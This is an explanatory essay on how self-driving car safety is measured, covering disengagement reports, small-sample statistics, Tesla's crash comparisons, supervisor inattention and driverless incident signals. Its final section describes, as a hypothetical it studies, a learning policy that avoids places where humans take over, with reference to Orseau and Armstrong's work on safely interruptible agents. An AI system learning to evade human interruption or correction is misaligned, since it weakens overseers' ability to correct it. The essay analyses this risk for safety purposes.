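For years, California required companies that tested self-driving cars on its roads to report their disengagements annually. Journalists and investors used the reports to rank the companies, but the figures weren't good enough for that. In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu ranked ahead of Waymo, with 18,050 miles per disengagement against Waymo's 13,219. But Baidu had driven only 108,300 miles, with six disengagements, while Waymo had driven about 1.45 million miles, with 110. Six disengagements are so few that, because of chance, Baidu's true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles. The companies also drove different routes and trained their own test drivers.

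California has now dropped these reports. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced the new rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV had concluded that companies were reporting too many routine takeovers that had nothing to do with safety. According to its statement of reasons, a company must now report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a system failure, which the DMV defines as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

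This removes the takeovers that only reflect a nervous or careful supervisor, which gives companies one less reason to discourage precautionary takeovers. But a policy can drive badly without anything malfunctioning. If the car plans to pass too close to a pedestrian while every sensor and computer works, a company could argue that no system failure occurred. The driver's correction would still be a valuable training example, but it might never appear in a public report.

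The new rules also provide for evidence that does not depend on a supervisor's patience. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* lists hard braking and vehicles that become stuck among the events companies must report. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a self-driving car apparently break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

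### What 20,000 miles without a takeover can prove

Suppose a new version drives 20,000 miles without a takeover. Its true takeover rate is probably not zero, because a car that needs help once every 30,000 miles would often complete the same distance without a takeover.

If takeovers happen independently at an average rate of *r* per mile, the probability of none in *n* miles is

*e*^(−*rn*).

To find the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence, we set this probability to 5 percent and solve for *r*:

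*r* = ln(20) / *n* = 3.0 / 20,000.

A car that needs more than one takeover every 6,700 miles on average would have had less than a 5 percent chance of finishing the 20,000-mile test without one. Statisticians call this calculation the "rule of three" because, when there are no takeovers, the upper limit on the takeover rate is about three divided by the distance driven. A single takeover during the test would have raised that limit to one every 4,200 miles.

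The same rule shows how much a regulator can learn from a minimum test distance. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before their makers can apply for deployment. Even 50,000 miles without an event would rule out only rates worse than one event every 16,700 miles.

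Deaths are far rarer than takeovers. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and the software would change many times along the way.

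Showing that one version is better than another also takes many miles. If the old version has ten takeovers in 20,000 miles and the new one has five over the same distance, the difference could easily be chance. Two equally good versions would produce a result at least this favorable to the new one about 15 percent of the time. With 40 takeovers against 20, over four times the distance, that probability falls below 1 percent.

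All these calculations assume that takeovers are independent and that the test miles resemble the miles customers will drive. If the 20,000 miles are the same 20-mile commute driven a thousand times, they are good evidence only about that commute.

### Tesla's crash figures

Crashes seem a more direct measure of safety than takeovers, but companies can compare them badly too. Tesla executives claimed in 2025 that a car using Full Self-Driving was ten times safer than a human driver. The Reuters investigation reprinted by Carrier Management found that Tesla had compared its own crashes in which an airbag inflated with American crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. Many crashes that require a tow are too mild to set off an airbag. When a former government statistician used airbag crashes for both groups, the advantage fell from ten times to about three.

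Even the factor of three doesn't show that the system makes driving three times safer. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, so Teslas are more likely to have automatic emergency braking and other recent safety equipment. Owners also use the system mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Tesla has since excluded its older Autopilot system from the figures and now claims a factor of seven, but it still uses the mismatched comparison.

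Which crashes are counted matters especially for takeovers. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) in June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal objected that Tesla counts a crash only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds. The federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Suppose the car is heading for a stopped lorry, and the driver takes control and swerves, crashing into a ditch eight seconds later. Tesla's figures would leave out that crash, although the car's plan led to it. But the 30-second window includes some crashes that the driver alone caused.

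The letter adds that Tesla's cars report crashes over a mobile connection, so a crash that destroys the equipment may go uncounted. Outsiders can't calculate a better rate, because NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars have driven. The senators asked NHTSA to start collecting data on mileage, road type and driving conditions.

Even with all that information, the figures would measure a car and a driver working together. If drivers prevent most of the crashes the car would otherwise cause, a low crash rate may reflect the drivers more than the car. Waymo's comparison avoids this problem because its robotaxis have no driver. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities and adjusts for road type and neighbourhood.

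### Fewer corrections, and less attentive supervisors

As a self-driving car improves, people take over less often, so each mile yields fewer corrections to train on. A million miles of supervised driving produce 100,000 corrections at one takeover every 10 miles, but only 100 at one every 10,000 miles. Ren and colleagues trained on 11,162 takeovers, and collecting that many at the lower rate would take about 112 million miles.

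The remaining takeovers may also be less informative. Suppose drivers take over 150 times in 10,000 miles, 100 because of the car's mistakes and 50 because they want a different route or parking space. If engineers fix 99 of the 100 mistakes, drivers will still take over 50 times for the other reasons. The share of takeovers caused by mistakes falls from two thirds to about 2 percent.

As Spencer and colleagues argue, engineers can also learn from the time when nobody intervenes. That helps with the shortage of corrections, because a good car drives a lot without intervention. But it depends on supervisors intervening whenever something goes wrong, and people are bad at watching for rare events.

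In Mackworth's 1948 study, *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial in small steps and reported the occasional double step. After the first half hour, they missed noticeably more double steps. *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation during a 4-Week Field Trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) found a similar decline in attention on the road. Ten of the volunteers drove a Volvo that could steer within its lane and control its speed. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as when they first got the car.

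Other evidence is more reassuring. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2019) examined almost 19,000 disengagements and concluded that drivers had stayed alert enough to handle the difficult ones. But Autopilot needed help often in those years, which gave drivers a reason to keep watching. The result may not hold for a car that goes months without a serious mistake.

A decline in attention can make a falling takeover rate thoroughly misleading:

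| | Car's mistakes | Noticed, leading to a takeover | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 90% noticed | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| New version, 60% noticed | 50 | 30 | 20 |

In this invented example, the new version makes half as many mistakes and takeovers fall by two thirds, but the number of mistakes that nobody catches doubles to 20. If engineers treat the lack of a takeover as approval, those 20 mistakes enter the training data as good driving.

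The best-known case of a supervisor who wasn't watching is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. The safety driver looked up from a phone about one second before the car hit her.

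The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber, which had stopped putting a second person in the car some months earlier. The company rarely checked the recordings from its driver-facing camera and had no adequate way of dealing with what the NTSB called "automation complacency", the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works.

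Days after the crash, The New York Times reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions. So supervisors can lose concentration while takeovers are still frequent.

Even a supervisor who reacts in time may not drive normally at first. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* that models of ordinary human driving don't fit a driver who is taking over, because the driver's perception, decisions and control are changing. The longer a driver has effectively been a passenger, the less an engineer should assume that the first seconds of the correction show good driving.

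With a camera facing the driver, engineers could count an uneventful mile as approved only if the driver was looking at the road, and give less weight to corrections that began with the driver looking up. They could also report the takeover rate separately for attentive driving, which would at least show whether a drop in takeovers came from better plans or from people looking away.

### What replaces takeovers when there is no driver?

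A driverless car has nobody in the seat to take over. Companies can still monitor collisions, hard braking, stuck vehicles, requests for remote help, police notices and complaints from passengers or people on the street. Most of these signals arrive after the car has done something wrong, whereas a safety driver often acts before that.

In November 2026, for example, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the robotaxis had driven through construction zones. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, quotes the DMV's judgement that they posed an "imminent hazard". If safety drivers had been on board, they might have taken over each time, and Waymo would then have had recordings of people steering around the cones. Without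 those recordings, its engineers know that the cars' paths were wrong, but they need another source for the right ones.

Developers could get examples from people who drive past similar roadworks by hand, or from simulation. *World Engine* shows how a computer can search recordings for scenes where the policy would fail, without waiting for anyone to object. Its researchers acknowledge that this search can only find kinds of failure that the recordings already contain. The rebuilt images also get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path, and the simulated pedestrians and cyclists don't always behave realistically. The reward covers collisions, lane keeping and progress but may miss subtler human preferences. A computer would therefore be much more likely to detect a path that hits a road worker than one that passes so close that the worker jumps back.

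The senators' letter proposes that companies also report incidents without a crash, including sudden stops, traffic violations, obstruction of emergency vehicles, and dangerous encounters with school buses, pedestrians and cyclists. Engineers could use these reports as "avoid" labels, which would reflect the judgement of people outside the car who had no control over it.

### Can a car learn to avoid being corrected?

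Some training methods lower the policy's reward when a person takes over. The policy can then increase its reward by driving better or by avoiding situations where people tend to take over. Suppose the shortest route crosses a busy junction that the car handles well, but where nervous drivers take over half the time. If the penalty is large enough, the policy will learn to take a detour.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied a closely related problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They asked how a machine that learns from rewards can be stopped by a person without learning to prevent or seek such interruptions. In their model, an operator's signal *I* is 1 when the operator wants to interrupt and 0 otherwise, and an interruption takes effect with probability *θ*. At each moment the machine follows

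- the operator's chosen behaviour with probability *θ* × *I*,
- its own policy with probability 1 − *θ* × *I*.

During training, *θ* rises towards 1, slowly enough that the machine can still try its own actions in every situation. Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if it eventually chooses the actions that would be best without further interruptions. It should neither avoid nor seek out the places where people interrupt it.

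Whether a learner meets this standard depends on how it calculates the value of an action. *Q-learning*, a common form of reinforcement learning, updates the value towards

reward + *γ* × (the value of the *best* action in the next situation).

*Sarsa*, another common method, uses

reward + *γ* × (the value of the action *actually taken* in the next situation).

Let *γ*, the weight on future rewards, be 0.9. The car earns 10 for crossing the junction, 6 for taking the detour, and nothing if the driver takes over at the junction. Drivers take over there half the time.

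| Learning rule | Value of approaching the junction | Value of the detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | Junction |
| Sarsa | 0.9 × (half of 10 + half of 0) = 4.5 | 5.4 | Detour |
| Q-learning with a takeover penalty of 8 | 9 − half of 8 = 5 | 5.4 | Detour |

Q-learning leaves the takeovers out of its value estimates because it always uses the best next action, even if a person prevented the car from taking it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that it is safely interruptible. Sarsa isn't, because it learns the value of the car's actual behaviour, which includes the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by replacing the action taken, in its update, with one that the machine's own policy would have chosen. They also show that an idealised learner, too demanding for any real computer, can be safely interruptible in a wide class of predictable environments.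 They leave open whether every kind of learner can be, and mention methods that adjust the policy directly instead of learning values. Some newer training methods for cars work this way.

The last row shows why a takeover penalty falls outside the guarantee. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as changing the machine's actions but not its task, whereas a penalty makes avoiding takeovers part of the task. Q-learning still finds the behaviour that earns the most reward, which is now the detour. Ending a training run at the takeover, as Kendall and colleagues did, has a similar effect.

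The proof for Q-learning also assumes a limited number of situations, each of which the machine can recognise and visit repeatedly. A driving policy receives camera images that never repeat exactly and estimates values with a large neural network, so the proof doesn't apply to it, even without a penalty.

If the car handles a junction badly, taking a detour to avoid takeovers there is a good choice until the car improves. The penalty alone can't distinguish a justified detour from an unnecessary one, because the policy loses the same amount whether the driver took over to prevent a crash or out of nervousness. It would lose nothing for a dangerous manoeuvre that the driver failed to notice.

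No driving system is publicly known to have learned to evade its supervisor's corrections. Kendall and colleagues warned that a policy might avoid difficult turns, but they didn't report that this happened. *World Engine* reports something similar, although its reward didn't involve takeovers. After training on replays of dangerous scenes in which the other traffic didn't react, one version of the policy succeeded in 87 percent of difficult test scenes, up from 74 percent. Its progress score fell from 46.7 to 32.5, so it became safer partly by making less progress. The full method succeeded in 89 percent of the scenes, with a progress score of 47.7.

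Engineers can look for the same pattern in takeover data. If the car now drives better, takeovers should fall at the same junctions in similar traffic, and the car should make as much progress as before. If they fall mainly because the car now waits longer or takes another road, the policy may only have learned where people tend to take over.
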